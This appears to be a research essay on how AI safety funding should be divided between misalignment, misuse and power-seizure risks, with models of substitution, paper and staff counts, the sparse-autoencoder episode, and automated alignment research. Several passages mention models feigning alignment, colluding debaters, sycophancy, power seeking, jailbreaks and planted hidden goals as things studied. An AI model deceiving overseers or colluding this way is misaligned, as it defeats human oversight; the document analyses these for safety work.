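Concentration gives the higher value when 1/ρ is below α, or in other words when αρ is above 1. Replacing ρ by 1 − 1/σ turns this into

σ > α/(α − 1), for α above 1.

Whether putting the whole budget into one area beats splitting it evenly does not depend on the size of the budget or the number of areas. No division in between does better than the better of these two, because S rises with the sum of the terms xᵢ^(αρ), and each term has increasing returns when αρ is above 1 and diminishing returns when αρ is below 1.

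The threshold is always above 1, so areas must be more than weakly substitutable for concentration to do better than an even split. The last three columns of the table show, for two areas, what concentration achieves as a multiple of what the even split achieves.

| α | σ must be above | σ = 2 | σ = 4 | σ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.71 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
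| 1.066 | about 16 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 1.05 |

The exponent 1.066 comes from the study of inventors in American cities. With returns that weak, concentrating effort beats an even split only if the areas are almost perfect substitutes, and even then it gains at most 5%. If σ is 2, concentrating loses nearly half of what an even split would have achieved. Nobody has measured σ for the routes to an AI catastrophe, so a funder with returns like these should be wary of risking such a loss for so small a gain.

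When σ is 1 or less, no α is large enough to make up for neglecting an area, because a higher α gives the favoured area more protection but leaves the neglected one at zero. At σ = 1, safety depends on a product, and one area with no protection makes the product zero. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so sᵢ^ρ grows without bound as sᵢ approaches zero, and the outer exponent 1/ρ then brings S towards zero.

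A token effort on the neglected area doesn't make concentration worthwhile either. Suppose σ is 1 and one of two areas gets a fraction f of the budget. Safety is then [4f(1 − f)]^(α/2) times what an even split achieves. For a 90:10 split, that is 60% with α = 1, 36% with α = 2 and 13% with α = 4. As in the weakest-link case, steeper returns increase the loss from an uneven split.

Areas can multiply and still deserve very unequal budgets. *when causes multiply*, a post about choosing between charitable causes, considers an outcome proportional to x₁^γ·x₂^δ. The exponents are *output elasticities*: if effort x₁ rises by 1%, the outcome rises by about γ%. Maximising γ ln x₁ + δ ln x₂ for a fixed total shows that effort should be in the ratio γ to δ. If γ is ten times δ, the first cause should get ten times as much effort. So a multiplicative model can recommend a 10:1 division because one area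 responds more to effort, though it never recommends giving an area nothing. (This is advice about the total, and an actor who controls only a small share of it may do best to back a single area.)

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) has a comparable threshold in a model of how machines take over tasks. When tasks substitute for each other, those with more data can attract more capital and so gather still more data, which could confine automation to a few tasks. But if σ is above 1 and below a limit set by how fast the returns to data diminish, machines still take over every task eventually and data growth stays balanced. Concentration in that model requires substitution strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, whereas in the safety model it requires increasing returns strong enough to overcome imperfect substitution.

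Cornes and Hartley also consider values of ρ above 1, which give the strongest contribution more than proportional weight. The condition αρ > 1 then holds even if returns within each area are constant. A ρ above 1 suits rival approaches to a single route, where one success may be enough, but it does not suit separate routes.

### Surviving several routes

A neglected route doesn't have to lead to catastrophe. Perhaps no small group ever tries to seize power with AI, or one tries and fails. The formulas so far exclude this possibility, because in them an area with no effort has zero protection.

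Let r₁(x₁) and r₂(x₂) be the chances that each of two routes leads to catastrophe after x₁ and x₂ units of effort. If the routes are independent, the chance of surviving both is

P = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

Economists also model production as a product of this kind. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the approach to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that model, output is a product of inputs and falls dramatically if one is missing. Economists call such models "weak-link", but they are less strict than Hirshleifer's minimum, since strengthening any input raises the product as long as no input is zero.

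Suppose each route starts with a 30% risk, which falls to 10% once the route receives 6 units of effort. Less effort than that doesn't reduce the risk at all, and effort beyond 6 units doesn't reduce it further.

| Budget | All effort on one route | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% |
| 12 | 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% |

With 10 units of effort, concentrating is better because it finishes one project and wastes only 4 units, while an even split finishes neither and wastes all 10. Adding two units makes an even split better, because the funder can then finish both projects.

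A product is largest when the sum of its logarithms is largest, so the best division depends on how effort changes ln(1 − r). For identical routes with risk r(x), all effort on one route beats an even split when

(1 − r(B))/(1 − r(B/2)) > (1 − r(B/2))/(1 − r(0)).

The second half of the budget must multiply a route's survival chance by more than the first half does. In the example with 10 units, the first 5 multiply it by 1 and the next 5 by 1.29, so the condition holds. With 12 units, the first 6 multiply it by 1.29 and the next 6 by 1, so it fails.

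Concentrating is better only if the second half of the budget multiplies survival on a route by more than the first half does, which is slightly harder than adding more percentage points. Suppose the first half would raise survival on either route from 70% to 80%, and the second half from 80% to 90.5%. The second half adds more points, but it multiplies survival by 1.131, compared with 1.143 for the first half. An even split is therefore better, giving overall survival of 0.80 × 0.80 = 64.0%, compared with 0.905 × 0.70 = 63.4% if the whole budget goes to one route.

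Real research probably lowers risk more gradually than the 6-unit step. A smooth S-shaped version is r(x) = 0.30/(1 + (x/5)²), which starts at 30% and falls to 15% after 5 units.

| Budget | All effort on one route | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | (1 − 0.123) × 0.70 = 61.4% | (1 − 0.221)² = 60.7% |
| 10 | (1 − 0.060) × 0.70 = 65.8% | (1 − 0.150)² = 72.3% |

Concentration does slightly better than splitting with the smaller budget and clearly worse with the larger one. The two strategies do equally well at a budget of about 6.45 units. If progress on the two routes added up instead, concentration would do better up to 1.41 times the halfway point, or 7.07 units. Multiplying the survival chances therefore shrinks the range of budgets where concentration does better by only about 9%.

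That reduction depends on how dangerous a neglected route is. Replace 0.30 by a general starting risk r₀, and call the chance of surviving a neglected route c = 1 − r₀. Setting c(1 − r(B)) equal to (1 − r(B/2))² and writing u for (B/5)² leaves, after simplification,

u² + (1 + c)u = 8c.

| Starting risk on each route | Concentration beats an even split below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.05 units |
| 30% | 6.45 units |
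| 60% | 5.52 units |
| 90% | 3.54 units |

The budget below which concentration is better falls to zero as c does. If a neglected route always led to catastrophe, concentration would never be right, as in the case of σ = 1. Concentration can be right here because people who neglect a route may still survive it, either by luck or because somebody else provides protection.

Neglecting route 2 also reduces the value of work on route 1. If r₂ is the risk on route 2, cutting the risk on route 1 by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by 1 − r₂ percentage points. That is 0.99 points if the risk on route 2 is 1%, 0.70 if it is 30%, and 0.10 if it is 90%. Someone who thinks every route carries a small risk can therefore nearly ignore the other routes when judging work on one of them. But anyone who is almost certain of a coup should think alignment research is worth little unless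 it also makes a coup less likely.

The chance of surviving the neglected route also caps overall survival. Even if alignment research cut the risk from misalignment to zero, survival would be 1 × 0.70, or 70%, as long as the risk from the other route stayed at 30%. On the smooth curve, splitting about 9.2 units evenly does better than unlimited effort on one route. With four routes at 30% each, complete success on one leaves survival at 0.70³, or 34%. A funder who concentrates is therefore betting that the budget will stay small, or that other people will deal with the remaining routes.

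Layers of defence on a single route combine differently. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) calculate the chance that a given risk causes human extinction by multiplying the chances that it gets past each of three layers: prevention, response and resilience. Halving any one of these halves the risk. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 12.5%. Cutting one layer's chance of failing to 12.5% lowers the risk to 3.1%, and so does cutting two layers' chances to 25% each. A perfect layer would remove the risk even if the others were weak.

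It is thus much easier to make up for neglecting a layer than for neglecting a route. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading effort over all three layers only when the budget is fairly large, because they expect each layer to have diminishing returns. They leave open how to divide effort between different risks, so citing layered defence as a reason to cover every route applies their model to a question it doesn't address.

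### When catastrophes share a cause

The product is correct only if the routes are independent, but one cause may affect several of them. For example, fierce competition might make companies skip both the tests for hidden goals and the tests for help with biological weapons. The table compares three kinds of overlap between two catastrophes that each have a 30% chance. Effort can cut either chance to 10%.

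| Overlap | Survival with neither cut | With one cut | With both cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Independent | 49% | 63% | 81% |
| None | 40% | 60% | 80% |

If the overlap is as large as possible, the less likely catastrophe threatens only worlds that the other one also threatens. The overall chance of survival is then the lower of the chances of surviving each catastrophe. This makes the problem a strict weakest link, so the first project achieves nothing until the second is finished. If the catastrophes never threaten the same world, their risks add up, and each project raises the chance of survival by 20 points whether or not anyone does the other. The size of the overlap may therefore matter as much as the shape of the returns curve.

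Some catastrophes could exclude each other because the first to happen prevents the second. Suppose a misaligned system takes over in 30% of possible futures, and a few people seize power in 30% of the remaining 70%. The total chance of a seizure of power is then 21%, and overall survival is 49%. Solving alignment would raise survival to 70%, as in the independent case, because the futures it rescues would also be exposed to a seizure of power. A funder who treated the 21% as fixed would wrongly expect survival to rise to 79%. Published estimates of each route's likelihood can lead to this mistake unless it is clear whether they are conditional on avoiding the other routes.

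### Work that protects two routes

In the weakest-link model, effort on one route does nothing for the others. Suppose instead that each unit of effort on route 1 also adds s units of protection to route 2, where s (without a subscript) is the size of the spillover. With constant returns, route 1 has protection x₁ and route 2 has protection x₂ + s·x₁.

Since x₂ is B − x₁, the protection on route 2 is B − (1 − s)x₁. As long as s is below 1, moving effort to route 1 raises protection there and lowers it on route 2. The minimum is therefore highest where the two are equal:

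x₁ = B − (1 − s)x₁, so x₁ = B/(2 − s).

Overall safety is also B/(2 − s), compared with B/2 when there is no spillover. The table uses a budget of 12.

| Spillover s | Effort on route 1 | Effort on route 2 | Protection on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

At s = 0.8, five-sixths of the effort should go to route 1, because work on route 1 also protects route 2. This holds even though returns are constant and safety is a strict weakest link, meaning it depends only on the worst-protected route. Spillovers can therefore justify concentration when safety is a weakest link, whereas increasing returns can't, however steep they are.

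Spillovers in both directions weaken this argument. If each unit on route 2 also adds t units to route 1, the two protections are equal when x₁/x₂ = (1 − t)/(1 − s), for s and t below 1. When s and t are equal, an even split is best again, although both routes are safer than without spillovers. The argument for concentrating on alignment therefore requires alignment research to help prevent misuse much more than research on misuse helps alignment.

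The size and sign of the spillover depend on the technique. *Constitutional AI* trains a model on feedback from another model that follows written rules. As *Misalignment or misuse?* points out, its developers acknowledged that this technique makes it easier to train harmful systems as well as helpful ones. The paper's basic reason to expect a negative spillover is that nobody could carry out a detailed plan with an AI system that pursued unpredictable goals of its own, and methods that make a system controllable remove that obstacle. *Corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct a system's goals, has the same drawback, because a person who gains control of a corrigible system can change its goals to mass murder.

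An AI company could try to train its systems to resist misuse, including by refusing to help with a coup. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes this protection as fragile, because a small amount of further training can remove it. The people who design a system are well placed to do that training, which is a serious weakness if the company's own leaders try to seize power.

*Robustness* research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile input, probably has a better spillover. If it succeeded, it could prevent a misaligned goal from appearing in new situations and stop users from talking the system out of its safeguards. *Misalignment or misuse?* finds no equally direct path from this work to a misuse catastrophe. However, a perfectly robust system would also resist correction, which would be dangerous if its developers had chosen its goals badly. Treating "alignment"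 in the formula as a single area with one value of s would hide these differences.

Some spillovers come from outside AI research. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify terrorists who release an engineered pandemic and an AI agent that deliberately kills humans as different kinds of extinction risk, but both have to reach people everywhere to cause extinction. Isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges might help people survive either. They would probably work better against a virus than against a capable AI system that was looking for them, and they would do little to prevent a dictatorship.

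### Complements and substitutes within AI safety

Some research areas within alignment are clearly substitutes. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In *amplification*, a person splits a hard task into easier ones that weaker AI systems can do, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result. Both are ways to supervise a system whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. If debate works well enough, having few people work on amplification does little harm.

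Other areas look like complements. Developers have to choose a training goal that captures what they want (*outer alignment*), and the system has to adopt that goal rather than another that earned the same rewards in training (*inner alignment*). Success at only one of these still leaves a system that pursues the wrong thing. It could even be worse than no progress if better training goals made systems more useful and more widely deployed while nobody knew how to make systems adopt those goals. Robustness and alignment may also be complements, since good behaviour that disappears under unfamiliar conditions offers little protection.

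Substitutes also make better backups when they fail under different conditions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined how far seven alignment techniques share seven *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. In their example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and any one of them is enough for safety. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance of disaster is still 10%.

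Even a modest shared weakness removes most of the benefit of having many techniques. Suppose that in 5% of cases some condition defeats every technique, and that independent faults bring each technique's total failure rate to 10%. One technique leaves a 10% risk. A second lowers it to about 5.3%, but another eight lower it only to 5.0%. Adding a technique that failed half the time would then halve the risk to 2.5%, if the shared condition didn't affect it. Dung and Mai accordingly recommend often choosing techniques with unusual failure modes over more reliable ones that fail in the same way as the rest.

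Dung and Mai found that the cheapest techniques share almost all of their failure modes. These techniques include *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and a variant in which an AI system gives the feedback. Both could fail, for instance, if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. Debate could expose such a model, but it would fail if the two debaters colluded. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal representations of concepts such as honesty, isn't vulnerable to collusion but could be fooled by early deception. Dung and Mai therefore think it might work well with debate. All but one of the seven techniques could fail if models generalised from alignment training in dangerous ways.

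This analysis is exploratory and rests more on argument than on experiments, and Dung and Mai stress that their lists of techniques and failure modes are incomplete. If they are right, a community that concentrates on alignment should spread its work across several families of techniques, which would reduce the gains from shared tools and specialised colleagues. Because the analysis covers only alignment, it doesn't show how many people should leave alignment to work on misuse or on seizures of power.

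The argument for treating separate routes as complements is that closing one leaves the risk from the others. Misuse is an especially plausible weak link, because someone who wants to cause harm can look for whichever method nobody has guarded against. Some alignment work may also make the neglected routes more dangerous. These are good reasons to reject perfect substitution, and a σ of 16 seems very hard to defend for routes as different as a takeover by a misaligned system and a military coup.

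There are equally good reasons to reject a strict weakest-link model. Most people who worry about these routes don't think that neglecting one makes catastrophe certain, and no single adversary chooses between misalignment, misuse and a coup. If the risks are moderate and mostly independent, it is better to model overall safety by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one. A small community can then be right to concentrate on one route, but a community that can bring two areas to maturity should usually do so.

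Shared causes of failure complicate this conclusion, because they bring the product closer to a weakest link. One of Dung and Mai's failure modes is an unwillingness to accept the *safety tax*, the extra expense or lost performance that comes with making a system safe. Competition could make companies refuse to accept it for both alignment and protection against misuse, however good the research was. Dung and Mai regard political action to make developers more willing and able to bear the tax as crucial. Such action could protect several routes at once, so it may have a larger spillover than most technical research and could be worth concentrating on even if its returns diminish from the start.

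## How AI safety effort is distributed and what its areas show

Whether the AI safety community is still small enough to concentrate on one area depends on how much effort each area gets now and whether returns still increase at that level. Counts of papers and people roughly measure effort. Measuring returns is much harder, because an area can grow quickly without each newcomer adding more than the last.

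### Papers by area

A July 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as mainly about AI safety, reliability, ethics or none of these, then assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 areas. The conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), although the 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS.

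Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including some on language processing and AI ethics. Silva mainly wanted to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. None of the 2,182 safety papers named such harm. The counts also show which areas attract researchers.

| Area | July 2026 classification | Silva |
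|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't check directly) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 37 |
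| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control (getting safe work from systems that may be misaligned) | 9 | 2 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| All safety papers, including other areas | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Some of the differences come from definitions. The July classification has more than twice as many papers on adversarial robustness and far fewer on red-teaming, but the two areas together make up 25% of safety papers in both counts. Silva also used a second stage to remove papers in which safety was only a side note, cutting the number from 3,172 to 2,182. The July total is still larger because it includes 2026.

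A broader definition of safety would change the results much more. Silva compared these labels with an earlier classification that counted robustness and explainability in general as safety. Of 1,882 papers labeled as safety in the earlier classification, Silva labeled only 27% as safety. The close match between the table's two columns is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifications behind them used nearly the same four classes and language models from the same company, DeepSeek.

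A count of papers at machine-learning conferences underrepresents policy, biology and unpublished work. Someone who improves the screening of DNA orders would probably publish in a biology journal or write a report for a government. Safety researchers also release many results as preprints and blog posts. Finding three biorisk papers in eight years is therefore weak evidence of how many people work on biological misuse.

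An area's share of papers can also mislead, because it can fall while the number of papers grows. Among the safety papers Silva counted, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, but the total grew from 34 papers to 1,282, so the number in this area rose from 19 to about 417. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because researchers who entered the field went into other areas, while its own count went from 6 papers to about 8.

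Most of the new authors also seem to come from outside the organisations that safety funders support. In the July data, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with full text available. These counts are lower bounds because the search covered a fixed list of names. This matters for the premise that other actors won't supply what is missing. A funder who pays for one more interpretability paper adds to an area that now grows largely without such funders.

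### People by area

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 620 full-time-equivalent staff work on technical AI safety and 489 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The analysis lists each organisation's size and assigns it to a single category, so readers can add up the staff in each category.

| Category | Active organisations | People |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 16 | 210 |
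| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 14 | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 3 | 29 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 |
| Control | 2 | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Other technical work | 9 | 30 |
| Governance | 16 | 223 |
| Non-technical research | 17 | 161 |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 |
| Other non-technical work | 3 | 26 |

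The technical rows add up to 624, slightly more than the published total, and Apart Research appears twice. A bigger problem is that each organisation has only one category. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) lists 13 safety teams there, only one of them called Interpretability. Google DeepMind's 30 people all count as miscellaneous research, although the company has a well-known interpretability team. The figure of 122 could therefore easily be too high or too low.

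The main criticism of the headcount is that it misses people who work on safety at organisations without a safety label, especially universities. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated its technical staff at 18, not the 10 in the table, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The table may also overcount in places. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed with 25 people, suggested that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The author accepted that the total measures people at AI safety organisations better than it measures the field.

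The field's growth is also uncertain. The analysis fits an exponential curve with 21% more technical staff each year, but it appears to treat each organisation's size as constant since its founding. If so, the curve mostly reflects the founding of new organisations and misses hiring at existing ones.

Paper counts and headcounts can't be combined to measure returns. Dividing the number of interpretability papers by the 122 people counted would be meaningless, because most of the papers have authors the headcount leaves out. Even with matching data, papers per person would measure output, not how much safer the world became.

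The headcount does suggest where increasing returns are most plausible. Only two of its ten interpretability organisations have more than 25 people, the breakpoint for physics groups in British universities. Control has 11 people at two organisations, so a few good recruits might make a large difference. But an area can look smaller than it is when some of its researchers work at organisations listed under other labels. Anthropic has a control team that the table doesn't show separately, and other companies work on control too.

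### The rise and fall of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is worth examining closely because many of its researchers adopted the same method and later tested whether it was useful. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A single number is usually hard to interpret because the model uses it for several unrelated concepts. The method these researchers adopted, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), is a separate network designed to split the activations into readable parts.

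It works in two steps. The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list f in which almost every entry is zero, and the decoder then rebuilds x from f as accurately as it can. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in f. A larger λ pushes more entries to zero. Researchers then look for texts that make a particular entry large. If they are all about bridges, for instance, the researchers label that entry "bridges".

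The method spread quickly after 2023 and had many of the features that produce momentum. The same procedure worked on different models, researchers could build on each other's training tricks, and a trained autoencoder was easy to share. Google DeepMind released hundreds of them for its open models in 2024 as Gemma Scope, so other groups did not have to train their own. Six of the ten interpretability organisations in the headcount date from 2024, and they employ 57 of the 122 people, though not all of them worked on SAEs.

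Momentum also narrowed what people worked on. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on SAEs. Both goals rested on the assumption that the method was worth improving, and neither tested whether it helped with a safety problem.

The team later ran such a test. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared how well SAEs and *linear probes* detected harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that differed from the training examples. A linear probe is a much simpler method that takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probes did better and took little compute. Because of this result and parallel work, the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research for the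 time being.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on other tasks. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that apparent advantages repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. The researchers had wanted SAEs to do better, which makes the result more convincing. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Kantamneni and colleagues also didn't rule out that SAEs help with other tasks.

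By the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that matter directly for safety, with regular tests on measurable tasks. It announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads the team, cited as one example Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model realises that it is being tested. In that research, adding a chosen direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Arb Research's companion page, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), estimates that 30 to 60 people work this way.

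SAE research shows that an area can have increasing returns by its own measures and still make little progress on the problem it is supposed to solve. Each new autoencoder or training trick made the next SAE paper easier to write. In the notation used for momentum, φ was probably well above 0 if A counts SAE results. But if A measures how well people can detect harmful requests, much of that work added nothing beyond what a linear probe could already do. A funder who looked only at the growing stock of results would have had good reason to put more people on SAEs.

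The team also recovered fairly quickly, perhaps partly because probes use the same activations as SAEs and researchers can read them with the same software, so most of the setup work remained useful. The team had also already begun to recruit for other work. In Google DeepMind's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, a call for applied interpretability researchers comes just before the negative results. Lock-in is likely to be worse in an area whose main investment is a special-purpose machine or a set of laws.

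It isn't clear that researchers should have spread out earlier. A field with more specialists in probes might have made the comparison sooner. But concentrated effort produced people who knew SAEs well enough to test them properly, so a failure was unlikely to come from a badly trained autoencoder. To separate these explanations, we would need a similar area that had stayed diverse, and there is no obvious candidate. The case also stands out for its dramatic reversal, so it may not be typical.

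Critics of the new direction dispute what counts as success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge interpretability against simpler methods on measurable tasks, only work that beats those methods survives, even if it adds no understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people can rarely say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, citing Newton and Darwin. If SAEs eventually lead to a theory of how models think, the linear-probe comparison will look like a poor reason to have left them. But a funder can't wait indefinitely for that, and any research area might prove useful later.

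### Returns to an area and returns to alignment

The SAE researchers were a group within interpretability, which is one area within alignment. Returns may increase at one of these levels and diminish at another, so evidence about SAEs or interpretability doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

Suppose progress in every alignment area follows the S-shaped curve x²/(x² + k²), where x is the number of people in the area and k is 100. Doubling one area's staff from 50 to 100 raises its progress from 0.2 to 0.5, a strongly increasing return. Doubling it again to 200 raises progress only to 0.8, whereas putting the extra 100 people into a second area would bring the total to 1.0. Four hundred people split evenly across four areas would achieve 2.0. So alignment as a whole has constant returns from 100 people upwards, as long as its staff grows in steps of 100 and equally good areas remain.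 If the best areas are staffed first, returns to alignment as a whole diminish, even though each area has increasing returns at first.

Returns can also diminish within each area but increase across areas combined. Suppose alignment requires both a good training goal and a way to make systems adopt it, x people working on either area produce x^0.75 units of progress, and total progress is the product of the two. Then 32 people split evenly make progress of 8 × 8 = 64, while 64 people split evenly make about 181, nearly three times as much. A donor who increased support for both areas together would see increasing returns, even though supporting only one would bring diminishing returns.

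Alignment probably contains both patterns. Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda describes interpretability as useful if other techniques fill the gaps it leaves. If that is right, interpretability is worth more when work on those techniques also goes well, so its value to alignment can't be judged from its own returns curve.

Areas within alignment also vary widely in size. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people "in some sense" work on adjusting trained models by optimising their output, most of them on teams at AI companies. It estimates that between 10 and 50 people work on removing dangerous knowledge from trained models. Thirty recruits would add at most 6% to the first area and could more than double the second. The advice to "put more people into alignment" covers both areas, although the marginal return could be very different.

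The large number also shows how much the headcount depends on what counts as alignment. If adjusting models to follow instructions counts, this one area has almost as many people as the whole technical field in the 2025 analysis. If it doesn't, alignment is much smaller and far more likely to be in the range of increasing returns. Anyone who claims that alignment is still too small should therefore say whom they counted. Arb Research's estimates are also rough, because it spent only about two hours on each entry.

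### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI labour could soon matter more than the number of people in an area. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking, and *sycophancy* (giving way to a user's false belief). Most of the experiments used small open models.

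For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They shared their code and results on a forum. On each of three to five public benchmarks, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method had closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. (This is the case σ = 1 from the previous section.)

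On all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, and the humans closed 20%.

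Those figures exaggerate the difference in research ability. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and improve it, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the figures as a direct comparison. Not counting computing power for training, the agents still cost far less than a human researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

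Labour this cheap could make it easier to start work in many areas at once. An agent can survey a literature in which no one on the team has training, and the same software ran the experiments on all ten failures. These failures included jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into helping with something harmful, so the approach can help with misuse as well as misalignment. For failures that already have benchmarks, this supports spreading effort more evenly, because starting on an eleventh failure takes little new work.

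Without a benchmark, however, the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues expect this problem with new or rare failures, and slow progress on failures that appear only when a model works independently for days. The earlier title of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader than the present one. Similar projects have also chosen problems with a clear score. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Anthropic's automated researchers beat humans at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

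Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why success on such tasks may not carry over to the rest of alignment. They distinguish tasks with clear criteria, such as proving a theorem, from tasks that lack them and that people systematically misjudge. An example of the second kind is deciding whether good behaviour in tests means that a much more capable system will be safe. Training agents to produce research that people approve of would leave in the mistakes that people tend to miss.

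Bowkis and colleagues argue that choosing between research directions is another task of this kind. An AI system that is excellent at improving a benchmark score may therefore be no help in deciding whether the benchmark's area deserves more effort. It could even make the decision worse if funders see rapid progress in easily measured areas and conclude that those areas have the highest returns.

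AI labour may also narrow the range of methods studied. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that already dominated the literature. For power seeking, 95% used the same family of methods. This convergence did little visible harm because scores kept rising and agents sometimes changed approach when another worked better. It would be much more dangerous where nobody can measure success. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same errors, so ten papers by such agents may provide little more evidence than one.

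This is likely to change where human effort is most useful. If agents can try hundreds of methods once a good benchmark exists, building the benchmark becomes the main setup work, and one person who does it well enables a great deal of useful work by agents. Human researchers would probably add more in areas where nobody yet knows what to measure, including most work on preventing a seizure of power, than by proposing the next method for reducing sycophancy.

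### Measuring returns by area

A useful study would begin with a yearly census that assigns people to areas by what they do, not where they work, and records their computing budgets. It would also need a measure of progress that stays the same as the area grows. For audits, researchers could plant hidden goals in a fresh set of models each year, keep the difficulty constant, and record what share the auditors find. If effort rose by 10% and the share of goals found rose by 15%, that would be a sign of increasing returns, provided nothing else had improved.

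Areas grow when they look promising, so when an area grows, something besides its size has usually improved too. A funder could isolate the effect of size by choosing at random between equally good applications from different areas, or by comparing groups that just received a large grant with those that just missed one. Results would take years, and an individual grant might be too small to change a whole area. Benefits that spread to researchers elsewhere would also be hard to count.

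Automated researchers allow a faster test of whether returns increase. Chen and colleagues used five agents for each failure. An experimenter could give the same failure to one, five and 25 agents, each for the same number of hours, and repeat every condition many times. If the average improvement with five agents were more than five times as large as with one, returns would be increasing over that range. Running the groups with and without a shared forum would show how much of the gain came from agents learning from each other.

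Chen and colleagues have already tried part of this. On sycophancy, removing the forum lowered the share of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Both results fit the idea that accumulated knowledge makes researchers more productive, but each condition was run only once, and the two starting figures differ by 6.1 percentage points, almost as much as the 6.2-point drop from removing the forum. Drawing a returns curve would also require varying the number of agents, and the curve would apply only to problems with a benchmark.

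## Specialised researchers in a balanced field

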